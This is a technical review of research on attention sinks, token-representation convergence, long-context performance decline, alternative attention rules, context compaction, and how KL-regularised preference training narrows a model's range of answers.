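One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows how a sink can be useful. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker. Of the vectors the head reads, the marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. Softmax forces the attention weights to sum to 1, but putting most of the weight on the marker leaves the current token's representation nearly unchanged, because a weight of 0.95 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes almost nothing.

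In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn attention sinks to avoid over-mixing, the excessive blending of token representations that leads to collapse. They predicted stronger sinks in longer contexts and larger models, because both should increase mixing.

To test the effect of context length, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying the length of the training sequences. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens formed almost no attention sinks, and sinks became much more common with longer sequences, although all the models reached similar losses. The sinks were measurable in the first 64 tokens of a text, so they are a lasting result of training rather than a reaction to a long input. The researchers suspect that further training would have sharpened the sinks, so short sequences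 may only delay them.

To study the effect of model size, they compared three models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family on 170 texts, again using the first 64 tokens of each. A head counted as having a strong sink if it gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention on average. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Model | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink | Heads without one |
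|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% | about 3,500 |

Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model falls on the first token in a typical prompt. The 78.3% in the table is a share of heads, not of attention. If 78.3% of heads give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention, the first token must receive at least about 63% of the total. The true figure could well be 80%, but the table doesn't establish it.

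The share of heads with strong sinks rises with model size, as predicted, but so does the number of heads without them. Each layer has about 17 heads without strong sinks in the 8B and 70B models and 28 in the 405B model. The larger models may have more specialised heads, like the apostrophe head, that are idle most of the time.

Sinks are also subject to dispersion. If all other tokens have equal scores, the first token's score must be about 5.5 higher than theirs to hold 80% of a head's attention among 64 tokens, and about 12.9 higher among 100,000. The Llama measurements don't show whether the sinks keep that lead in a long document.

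In the most direct test of the over-mixing account, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. In Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when they removed the opening marker, and the attention patterns became smoother. But removing the marker may do more than remove the sink. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always in first position, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 without it. That is roughly equivalent to going from 15 equally likely next tokens to 1,900. If Gemma 7B depends on its marker to a similar degree, the Shakespeare test compares a working model with one that can no longer predict text well.

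A small model trained without a fixed marker still formed an attention sink on whatever token came first, in about 65% of its heads by a looser threshold of 0.3. Position therefore matters more than the marker. Blocking the sink in a model like this would be a cleaner test of what the sink prevents.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemma 7B to add up increasingly long lists of numbers, and measured how far its final-layer token vectors were from their average. The vectors were further from the average with the marker than without it, and the gap widened as the prompts grew. This does measure rank collapse against length, but they didn't divide the distance by $\sqrt{n}$, so the gap would widen even if it stayed constant per token.

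Other researchers explain sinks without appealing to over-mixing. In 2019, studies of the earlier model BERT described heads that do nothing by attending to an uninformative token. More recent work cited by Barbero and colleagues traces sinks to a few extremely large entries in the hidden states, or to particular directions in the vector space. The recent findings concern how sinks form, so they are compatible with several explanations of why models have them. The need for a way to do nothing can explain the apostrophe head on its own, and perhaps the trend with model size. It explains the effect of training length less well, because an idle head also has to put its attention somewhere in a 128-token text.

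*The Devil is in the Spectrum* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that sinks cause rank deficiency and make tokens harder to distinguish. In one sense this must be true. If every token gives all its attention to the first, the head returns the same vector for all of them, and its output has rank 1. The effect on the tokens depends on how long that vector is compared with the token vectors to which the model adds it. A long vector moves every token in the same direction and raises their cosine similarity, while a short one changes almost nothing, because the residual connection keeps the tokens distinct. The apostrophe head adds a short vector, but one head cannot show which case is typical.

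### Tokens of one input

*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that tokens within a single input become more alike in deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The covariance between different tokens' hidden states generally rose with depth, and their effective rank fell or stayed low. Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors is spread across. A thousand vectors of equal length, spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, have an effective rank of 50, even if each vector has 4,096 entries. Versions of the models trained for both retrieval and text generation showed this tendency more strongly, so further training can change how similar the tokens become.

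This result is about depth, and the same decline could occur at 100 tokens or 100,000. Measuring the effect of length takes care because ten tokens cannot occupy more than ten directions, so effective rank can rise at first as a text grows, even if the tokens are becoming more alike. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) describes a method for prompts of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, where this limit no longer matters. For each full-attention layer, the researchers stack all the token vectors into a matrix before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward network, and measure how evenly the variation is spread across directions. They average these spectra over prompts and three training runs before computing the rank, which reduces noise but also hides any single prompt that collapses. They apply the method to models with 0.6 billion parameters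 and attention heads of different sizes.

In ordinary text, a related measure does fall as context grows, after first rising. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) measures correlation dimension, which is how quickly the number of close pairs of points grows as the definition of "close" loosens. Points along a line have dimension 1, and points across a flat surface have dimension 2. For the small model Pythia-1B, the dimension rose from about 3 to about 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then fell gradually to about 6.5. Small Qwen and Llama models followed a similar pattern. The later fall is consistent with convergence, but 6.5 is still about twice the starting value. Predictions also improve with context, and a model that is more certain about the next word may pass through less varied states without having lost information.

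None of these studies measures how token similarity changes in ordinary prose as the context grows from a thousand tokens to a hundred thousand in a current, full-sized open-weight model. The direct evidence that token vectors converge as the context grows comes mostly from the Gemma experiments, which used strings of digits and sums in models from 2024.

### Different inputs

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) compares the last token's hidden state across 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The average cosine similarity between prompts was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it varied little from layer to layer. By contrast, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) compared tokens within the same prompt and found that similarity increased with depth in Llama. Schulte and Rügamer consider this increase unsurprising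 because tokens influence one another at every layer, but only within a prompt.

The distances between prompts grew through the layers, but so did the lengths of the vectors. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, two vectors of length 10 are 6.3 apart, and two of length 100 are 63 apart. Transformers of this type normalise each vector before the next attention step, so greater distance doesn't necessarily make prompts easier to distinguish. The angle between two vectors is the better guide, and it stayed roughly constant.

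*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) offers evidence on context length that seems to contradict the convergence claim. The researchers fed 262,144 text samples into Llama 3.2 1B and estimated the entropy of the hidden states at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token. This entropy measures how varied the states are across texts, not how widely a head spreads its attention. In each layer, it rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later in deeper layers.

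This is compatible with the theorem on representational collapse, which concerns texts that differ by one repeated token. Unrelated texts can stay far apart even if near-duplicates merge. The researchers interpret the plateau as a sign that each layer has a fixed capacity, and that the model discards or distorts further information once a layer is full. Another possibility is that distant text adds little to the prediction of the next word, so representing more of it would barely improve the prediction.

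*Rep2Text* (2025) tests more directly how much of a text survives in one vector. It trains a decoder to reconstruct the whole input from the last token's representation at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, and scores the result with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words. The score was about 0.60 with 8 tokens of input and about 0.36 with 64. General topic and named entities survived better than exact wording. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 0.46 at 16 tokens and 0.30 at both 128 and 256.

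Although the share of matched tokens falls from 60% to 36%, their number rises from very roughly 5 of 8 to 23 of 64. Some of these matches will be common words that a decoder could guess. In later layers, the last token can still attend to every earlier token, so its vector may gain detail that was missing at layer 10.

### Moments of one generation

In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B while it wrote a long text in many sections. They averaged the states over 64-token windows and all layers, then computed each window's cosine similarity to an early window at token 100. They did the same for a modified decoding method that makes the next section's title more probable once a section is long enough and stops the model from ending early.

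| Tokens generated | Ordinary decoding | Modified decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Under ordinary decoding, the hidden states moved away from where they started. He et al. call this representational drift and attribute the model's failures on long texts to it. Drift is compatible with convergence, because a vector can move away from an early state while its neighbours become more alike. If the model had begun to repeat itself around token 5,000, all the later windows would resemble one another and be about equally similar to the start. The measured similarity to the start does stay between 0.30 and 0.34 from that point on.

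The text itself gives some reason to suspect this. He and colleagues report that 69% of three-word sequences in the ordinary model's output were repeats, compared with 4% under the modified method. The first figure had a standard deviation of 36 points, so some outputs were probably far more repetitive than others. Outputs as long as 10,000 tokens are also unusual for this model, which averaged 445 words when they asked it for a story in 100 sections. The modified method is an imperfect control because its recurring titles make later passages more like the opening.

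Attention patterns in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, suggest the same thing. For about 1,500 tokens, its attention to the instructions in the prompt peaked at the start of each new section. Then it dropped to nearly zero and the text became repetitive. Dispersion alone would produce a gradual decline as the text grew, so the sudden drop suggests that the model had entered a different state. He et al. treat the link between the loss of attention and the repetition as a correlation, since the repetition could just as easily have caused the loss of attention. Comparing the hidden states from the late windows would show whether they had converged. In a repeating loop, their cosine similarity should be close to 1.

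## Long-input tests and changes to the attention rule

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's most capable models, on a row of ones with a single 0 at the end. They asked for the last digit, and at about 300 digits the model began to answer 1. It did much better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit. This fits the over-squashing bound, in which early tokens have the most routes to the final vector.

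The model did better when the prompt included a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1, and also when the string alternated between ones and zeros. If the hint helped the model find the last digit, the digit was still available to its attention heads, which had failed to pick it out without the hint. But the correct answer was 0 every time, so the hint may only have changed the model's guess.

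Counting went no better. The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a string and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, whether or not it was told to work step by step, and its most common answer by far was 100. A model that cannot distinguish 95 ones from 105 might well fall back on a round number that is common in its training text, but so might a model that never learned to count. Counting also gets harder as the string grows, so it is a poor test of the effect of length alone.

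### Tests that hold the task fixed

A better test keeps the task the same and adds only irrelevant text. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, July 2025) tested 18 models this way, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. All three researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly.

They hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text made of essays or scientific papers, and asked a question that only this sentence answered. For each question they wrote eight needles, some worded closely to the question and some much less direct. They tested each needle at eight text lengths and 11 positions.

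Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster for the less direct needles, though the stronger models could find even those in short texts. Dispersion would produce this pattern, because an indirect needle presumably gets a smaller lead in attention score, and the lead a token needs grows with the logarithm of the input length. Competition would too, because a longer text contains more sentences that resemble the question as closely as an indirect needle does.

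Hong and colleagues also added distractors, sentences that almost answer the question. If the question was about a college classmate's best writing advice, for example, a distractor gave a professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The effect was larger in longer texts. The position of the needle made no notable difference.

Du, Tian and colleagues (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025) tried to separate a model's ability to find information from its ability to use it. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, split each into facts and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They also checked whether the model could recite the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet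 its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler. On an easier task, adding up three of 50 listed variables, its accuracy fell from 96% to less than half that by about 7,000 tokens.

The model recited the passage in a separate run, which weakens the claim of perfect retrieval. When reciting, it can use each word to find the next. To solve the problem, it must find the right number without that help, so it may miss a fact it could have recited.

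Replacing the filler with blank spaces did not remove the problem. After 25,000 spaces, one model correctly calculated that the variable x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and left the task unfinished.

In the most informative control, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. This left the same number of tokens competing for attention as in the short prompt, which rules out dispersion over the filler, yet accuracy still fell by a similar amount. The remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question, which affects attention scores in models with rotary position encoding. But accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the filler and removed the distance by putting the facts directly before the question. Neither dispersion nor distance is therefore necessary for the decline, though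 each may contribute when present.

Results varied widely among the commercial models in the study. With 30,000 spaces between facts and question, GPT-4o's score on general-knowledge questions fell by 1.0 points and Claude 3.5's by 67.6, although both started at about 82. Gemini's maths score rose by 6.2 points. If the attention formula alone caused the decline, models that share it should not differ this much, so training probably matters too.

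| Test | What it rules out | What could still explain a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Counting ones in longer strings | Nothing | A harder task, dispersion, few long training examples |
| Same needle and question, more text | A harder question, the needle's position | Near-matches in the text, dispersion, few long training examples |
| Blank spaces as filler | Distracting content | Dispersion, distance, few long training examples |
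| Masked filler | Distracting content, dispersion | Distance, few long training examples |
| Facts directly before the question | Distance | Dispersion, distracting content, few long training examples |

All five tests leave open the possibility that models handle long inputs badly because they saw few of them in training.

### Scores of more recent models

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, report long-input scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. For the scores below, they put the input directly into the prompt.

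| Test | Input length | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-Stars: recover all 32 hidden numbers | 4,000 to 128,000 tokens | 76.6% | 65.1% |
| AA-LCR: reason across several documents | about 100,000 tokens on average | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| LongBench v2: multiple-choice questions on long texts | 8,000 to about 2 million words | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Needle in a haystack | 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens | 80.0% | 60.0% |
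| RULER: synthetic retrieval tasks, share of answers found | 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| BABILong: facts scattered through books | 64,000 to 1 million tokens | 70.7% | 67.1% |

Counting-Stars texts fit within both models' context windows, the most text each can process at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was 99.3%. If it missed each number independently 0.7% of the time, it would recover all 32 about 80% of the time, close to the actual 76.6%. So it rarely misses any individual number, even in texts hundreds of times longer than the strings on which Gemini 1.5 failed. The comparison favors the newer model, because a marked number in ordinary prose is easier to pick out than one digit among identical digits.

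The scores for longer inputs are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, less than the shortest RULER input, and Belcak and colleagues do not explain how they handled texts longer than this. The token counts suggest that both models received less than the full text. If the 550 BABILong questions are spread evenly over five lengths that double from 64,000 to a million tokens, the inputs should total about 216 million tokens, but the reported totals are 72 million for Opus and 69 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the errors on the longest inputs may therefore concern passages the model never received.

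### Sharper attention and exact zeros

Veličković and colleagues proposed adaptive temperature, a change to the attention rule that applies while a trained model runs. It measures the entropy of a head's attention weights and, if the entropy is high, divides the scores by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If that gap is 5.69, the average in Gemma 2B, doubling it raises the largest possible weight at 4,000 tokens from 0.07 to 0.96. But adaptive temperature cannot correct a head that gives the wrong token the highest score.

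Log-length scaling makes the correction depend on the number of tokens $n$. In the version known as SSMax, the model multiplies every score by $c \log n$, where $c$ is a learned constant. If the right token scores $\Delta$ above all the others, its weight is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + n^{\,1 - c\Delta}}$$

With $c\Delta = 1.2$, the weight rises from 0.80 at a thousand tokens to 0.94 at a million, whereas with $c\Delta = 0.8$ it falls from 0.20 to 0.06. The direction changes at $c\Delta = 1$, the critical scale from the theory.

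Some working models include a milder correction of this kind. The early Qwen models used a log-length multiplier, and YaRN, a method for extending trained models to longer inputs, includes one that grows with the logarithm of the extension. Hong and colleagues used YaRN to extend Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, but they still report that performance declined as inputs grew longer in all their experiments.

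A single multiplier may also be wrong for many heads. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter model and let each head learn its own scaling. The heads learned very different patterns, and a simple logarithmic rule fitted many of them poorly.

Their own proposal replaces softmax with α-entmax, an attention rule that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero:

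$$a_k = \left[ (\alpha - 1)\, s_k - \tau \right]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of token $k$, the brackets turn negative values into zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the rule becomes softmax. In the earlier example, "the dog chased the", the scores were 0, 2, 2 and 1. With $\alpha = 2$ the threshold is 1.5, so "dog" and "chased" each get a weight of 0.5 and both occurrences of "the" get zero. Adding a million tokens with scores below 1.5 would not change these weights. With $\alpha = 2$, a token gets all the attention if its score is at least 1 higher than every other, whatever the input length, whereas softmax needs a lead that grows with $\log n$ to keep most of the attention on one token.

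The protection depends on the scores, because if thousands of irrelevant tokens score nearly as high as the relevant one, they also pass the threshold and the weights spread out again. The paper therefore proves only that, with α-entmax, the last-token representations of some inputs stay apart at any length. Vasylenko and colleagues tested this on a pair of inputs they built. The distance between the two vectors shrank towards zero with softmax but stayed clearly above zero with α-entmax up to 128,000 tokens.

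A fixed threshold can also exclude too many tokens. The highest scores tend to rise further above the rest in longer inputs, so a head that needs many tokens may keep only a few. The researchers therefore added a multiplier, $\delta + \beta (\log n)^{\gamma}$, that each head adjusts to its input. A negative $\gamma$ lets the head spread its attention more evenly as the text grows.

The resulting method, ASEntmax, was 95.3% accurate at 65,000 tokens on a task that required recalling values paired with keys, after training on sequences of only 64 tokens. It extrapolated better than softmax, adaptive temperature and SSMax, and in ordinary language modelling it had higher retrieval accuracy at eight times the training length. All the methods improved with a position scheme that combines attention heads without position information and heads that penalise distance, so long-range accuracy depends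 on position encoding as well as the attention rule.

Learned sinks leave softmax in place but add an extra term to its denominator:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j} + e^{b}}$$

The constant $b$ is learned and does not correspond to any token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models include such a term. If the sum over the real tokens is small compared with $e^{b}$, most of the attention goes to this term, and the head can add little to the token's representation without needing the first-token sinks that arise in ordinary training. However, the term reduces all the real tokens' weights in the same proportion, so it cannot make the right token stand out from the others.

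### Retrieval from a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested SSMax and a learned sink at a much larger scale, along with a method that restricts the higher layers to attending to a shortlist of documents. They put up to 10,000 short documents, about a million tokens in total, into a model's context and asked which one answered a query. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, to reply with the right document's four-digit code, and named the trained model BlockSearch. Each training context contained 256 documents.

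Its design rules out distance as an explanation. Position numbers restart at every document, so adding documents doesn't move the right one further from the query. The query can attend to everything, but a document's tokens can attend only to that document, so their representations also stay almost the same as the collection grows.

The task gets harder as the collection grows, because larger collections contain more documents that closely match one of the queries. To measure this effect, Gollapudi and colleagues trained a conventional retriever from the same base model on the same data. This retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors and picks the closest match. It doesn't apply a softmax over the collection when it searches, so dispersion cannot affect it.

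The table gives the percentage of queries for which each system's first choice was correct. MS MARCO contains web searches, and HotpotQA contains questions that draw on more than one document.

| System | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |
| BlockSearch | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
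| BlockSearch with learned sink | 96.5 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| BlockSearch with SSMax | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| BlockSearch with document selection | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| BlockSearch with SSMax and document selection | 95.5 | 20.5 | 97.5 | 72.5 |

(For a few of these entries, the paper's text gives figures that differ by up to two points.)

The result is clearer on HotpotQA than on MS MARCO. With 10,000 HotpotQA documents, the conventional retriever still finds the right one for 79.5% of queries, so the task remains feasible, but BlockSearch drops almost to zero. On MS MARCO, the conventional retriever also falls, by 75 points, so most of BlockSearch's decline could come from harder competition among documents.

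Comparison with the conventional retriever also weakens the evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tested it on MS MARCO without any special training, and its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2% as the collection grew. They present this as the same degradation in a commercial model. But its score was within 4 points of the retriever's at every collection size, so the harder collection could account for nearly all of the fall. Dispersion may still be why Gemini, a far larger model, didn't beat the small retriever.

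To find out what goes wrong inside BlockSearch, the researchers examined layer 19 just before the model writes the first digit of a code. They split the layer's attention output into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, wrong documents replaced the right one as the main source of this output. The right document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the length of the whole output vector fell by only 36%.

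The outputs for different queries also became more alike, with their median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 at 500 documents to 0.90 at 10,000. Here, a trained model working on real text lost distinctness and accuracy together. Its vectors still carried enough information to produce 78 different codes for 100 queries, but almost all of the answers were wrong.

Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the failure to dispersion, which they call attention dilution, but their measurements suggest that the number of documents explains only part of it. In the six layer-19 heads that do most of the retrieval, the right document's share of attention fell from 0.82 to 0.002. Having twenty times as many documents of the same kind would have divided its odds by 20, leaving a share of about 0.19, but the odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. The right document's highest raw score also dropped, from 25.3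 to 13.9.

The documents' key vectors barely change as the collection grows, so the query vector must have changed. By layer 19, the model has already mixed information from thousands of irrelevant documents into that vector. Dispersion in the lower layers may therefore have made the query vector a worse match for its target in the higher layers. The query vector may instead have gone wrong because training never included more than 256 documents at once.

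The learned sink barely helped. The main evaluation was not a direct test of it, because the researchers trained the model with the sink and then switched it off. Switching it back on raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 2.5% to 2.8%.

SSMax recovered much more, with the same 256-document training contexts and all 10,000 documents still competing for attention. This is the study's best evidence that insufficiently sharp attention caused much of the collapse. Even with SSMax, the right document received only about 1.9% of the attention in the retrieval heads, compared with 0.2% without it, so a document can determine the answer with a very small share of the attention.

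Document selection worked best on HotpotQA. At layer 16, the model ranks the documents by attention score and passes only the top 256 to the higher layers. The top 256 included the right document for 96% of MS MARCO queries. Each training context also contained 256 documents, so selection both reduces dispersion and gives the higher layers the same number of documents as in training. The improvement could come from either effect or both.

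The researchers repeated the measurements on a second small model, SmolLM2-360M, and found the same pattern. Neither change to BlockSearch removed the effect of length. On LIMIT, where the task is to find which person in a collection of short biographies likes a particular thing, the version with both SSMax and document selection fell from 50.1% with 46 biographies to 13.5% with 10,000. That was still higher than the conventional retriever, which scored 2.9% with 10,000.

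### Keeping the context short

Belcak and colleagues avoid long inputs instead of changing how models process them. In their main method, compaction, a model working on a long task stops and writes itself a brief when its context reaches a set length. It then continues in a new context that contains only the task and the brief. The best briefs kept the original instructions, the current plan and any facts needed for the remaining work, and left out most of the history.

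Six benchmarks tested long tasks, including fixing software bugs and answering questions from Wikipedia. Limiting the context to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, instead of keeping the full history, changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compacting after every action also had little effect on accuracy. On one set of software bugs, Opus went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84.4% to 82.4%.

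Smaller open-weight models did worse. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, all five that the researchers tested lost accuracy on the same bugs, and one of them, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%. The researchers attribute that drop mainly to the model's wordy output, which left little room for progress between compactions.

For tasks with long inputs, they stored the documents as files and gave the model search tools so it could read only the passages it needed. On AA-LCR, this raised Opus's score from 65.0% to as much as 84.0%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 82.0% to 83.0%. Du and colleagues had earlier tested a simpler version in which the model first recites the relevant passages, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains them. This improved GPT-4o's RULER scores by up to 4%.

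Developers using a strong model can often search documents and keep notes instead of filling the context window. This can also save money. On the three open-weight models for which Belcak and colleagues measured this, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. However, a brief may omit something the model needs later. The researchers suggest keeping the full history in a searchable file, though this helps only if the model detects that something is missing.

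These results do little to explain why long contexts cause problems. In the coding tasks, the longest context in a typical full-history run was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so length had limited opportunity to hurt performance. Search tools remove distracting text, reduce the number of tokens competing for attention and bring the evidence closer to the question, all at the same time. They also lead the model to do more work. On AA-LCR, the models wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question with the documents in the prompt, and about 3,000 when they searched for passages themselves. Some of Opus's 19-point gain may come from that extra reasoning, so a fairer comparison would allow as much reasoning when the full documents are in the prompt.

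## Why training on preferences should narrow the range of answers

A mathematical argument also supports the claim that preference training makes a chat model's answers more alike. For each prompt, the RLHF objective (average reward minus a KL penalty) has an exact solution, which shows which answers should become rarer and by how much.

### The optimal policy

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is the distribution from which it draws its answers. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model, the objective is the average of $r(y) - \beta\,(\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the model's own answers. To find the best policy, define

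$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \log Z)$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi^*$. That average is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi^*$. DPO aims for the same one.

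*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, 2022) treats this kind of training as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies this to tasks where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to write one correct answer as another, so is the optimal policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. A narrow range of good answers after training must therefore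 come from unequal rewards, from a reference model that was already uneven, or from training that misses the optimum.

### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives the two answers equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that reproduces this split is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so it gives A 98% of the time and B 2%.

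Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, its probability under the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. They put the usual values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. For two answers that start out equally likely, this gives:

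| Raters who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The same calculation applies to groups of answers. If raters care only whether a suggested drink is tea or coffee, every wording of "tea" gets the same reward, and the total probabilities of tea and coffee follow the formula.

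Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to wording, writing that a model trained this way would pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters had no strong preference. That is true only if the raters lean slightly one way and $\beta$ is small. If the raters are split exactly 50/50, the reward gap is zero, and the model should keep using both words as often as before.

Amplifying a majority is also sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. If 40% of raters missed a factual mistake in answer B, a model that gives A 98% of the time is better than one that copies the 60/40 split. The formula amplifies the majority whether the disagreement comes from such errors or from differences in taste.

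The numbers in the table depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. They also apply to a fully trained model. Stopping early generally leaves the model closer to the reference, so a real model's range of answers may narrow less than the table shows.

### Preference collapse

Setting $\beta$ to 1 would stop the amplification, but the model's answers still wouldn't match the raters' preferences unless the reference model gave each answer equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose the reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while 40% of raters prefer A and 60% prefer B. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy weights each answer by the product of its two shares, which is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ for A and $0.2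 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ for B. The trained model therefore still gives A 73% of the time.

As the reference model's preference for A approaches 100%, so does the trained model's, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. In the 80/20 example, setting $\beta = 0.1$ would make the model give B, the answer raters prefer, about 94% of the time. It would give both answers equally often only near $\beta = 0.29$. Changing $\beta$ therefore usually changes which answer dominates but doesn't produce an even mixture.

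Xiao and colleagues looked for preference collapse in practice by generating two random answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B. The reference models very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward models spread their preferences more evenly. The researchers suspect that this imbalance comes from differences in length, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1.

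This is weak evidence that the reference models had little variety. If a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, a particular 50-token answer is $2^{50}$ times as likely as a particular 100-token answer, so their shares of the pair's combined probability are almost exactly 100% and 0%. But the model can write $2^{50}$ different 50-token answers, all equally likely.

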